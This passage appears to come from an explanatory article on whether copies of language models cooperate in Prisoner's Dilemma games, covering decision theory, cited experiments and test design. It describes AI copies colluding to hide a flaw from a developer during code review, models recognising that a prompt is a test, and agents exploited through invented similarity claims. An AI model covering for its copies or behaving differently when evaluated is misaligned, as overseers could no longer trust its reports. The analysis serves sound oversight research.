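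The higher payoff doesn't make those judgements accurate, and even real agreement on exam questions may only mean that both models know the answers. A better test would change what one model sees and check whether the resulting change in its choice predicts the other model's choice. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln that comes closer to testing the relevant distinction. The study told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, and found that cooperation was more closely linked to expected shared reasoning than to shared model identity.

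The samples are small (a rate of 70 per cent means seven answers out of ten), and several of the models are cheaper versions of their makers' flagships. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players. All these games mention payoffs the model never receives, in a format it has probably read about many times. During its training, Kimi K2.6 considered whether one prompt was testing its reasoning and concluded that "it's clearly inviting superrational reasoning". A model that cooperates because it thinks the examiner wants it to may behave differently in a real negotiation.

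When a language model writes a program for an open-source game, researchers can run the program against an exact copy, a program that always defects and one that always cooperates, then compare the results with the model's description of what it would do. But cooperation in these games reveals less about decision theory, since even a designer who accepts CDT has good reason to submit a program like FairBot. An experiment meant to separate CDT from its rivals should also include a version in which neither program can read the other.

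### Whether copies should cooperate

A developer may not want a system to score high on these tests, although the word "cooperate" suggests otherwise. Conitzer and Oesterheld, who work on making cooperation between AI systems easier, point out that cooperation is sometimes unwelcome. In the original story of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players are suspects who cooperate by staying silent so that the police can't convict them of the more serious crime.

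A developer can be in the position of the police in the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier. Suppose one copy of a model writes some code, another reviews it, and the developer asks each separately whether the code contains a hidden flaw. Both copies would prefer the flaw to stay hidden, and their payoffs are the same as the prisoners', with silence as cooperation. CDT agents would both report the flaw. Copies that treat their choices as dependent would both stay silent, without exchanging any message the developer could intercept.

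A larger reward for reporting alone has no effect on exact copies that can't choose differently, because neither ever reports alone. The developer would instead have to raise what each gets when both report from 1 to more than 2. If the copies can randomise independently, a large enough reward for reporting alone has some effect. Raising it from 3 to 5 would lead each copy to report a quarter of the time.

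Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against their users or third parties, and that widespread similarity could cause many systems to fail at once, for instance in financial markets. They also warn that someone could manipulate an agent with a made-up similarity score. For example, a supplier could tell a customer's purchasing agent that their two systems are 95 per cent alike and then exploit its cooperation. The models that cooperated based on random coin tosses would be easy to exploit in this way.

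The disposition is still worth measuring. A developer who uses one copy to check another needs to know whether the two will cover for each other, and a firm that sends an agent to negotiate needs to know how the agent will respond to a claim that its counterpart is similar to it. The disposition also seems to shift from one model to the next, and probably not every developer intended this. However, models may learn to recognise published tests, which would make later results less reliable.

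Deciding what to aim for is harder, because the same model may review code in one setting and negotiate with a near-copy in another. A developer might want it to report on its copies but cooperate with them when their users would all benefit. The experiment with Kimi K2.6 suggests that training a model to defect in one kind of game can change its answers about other kinds, so the developer would have to test both settings after training for either one.
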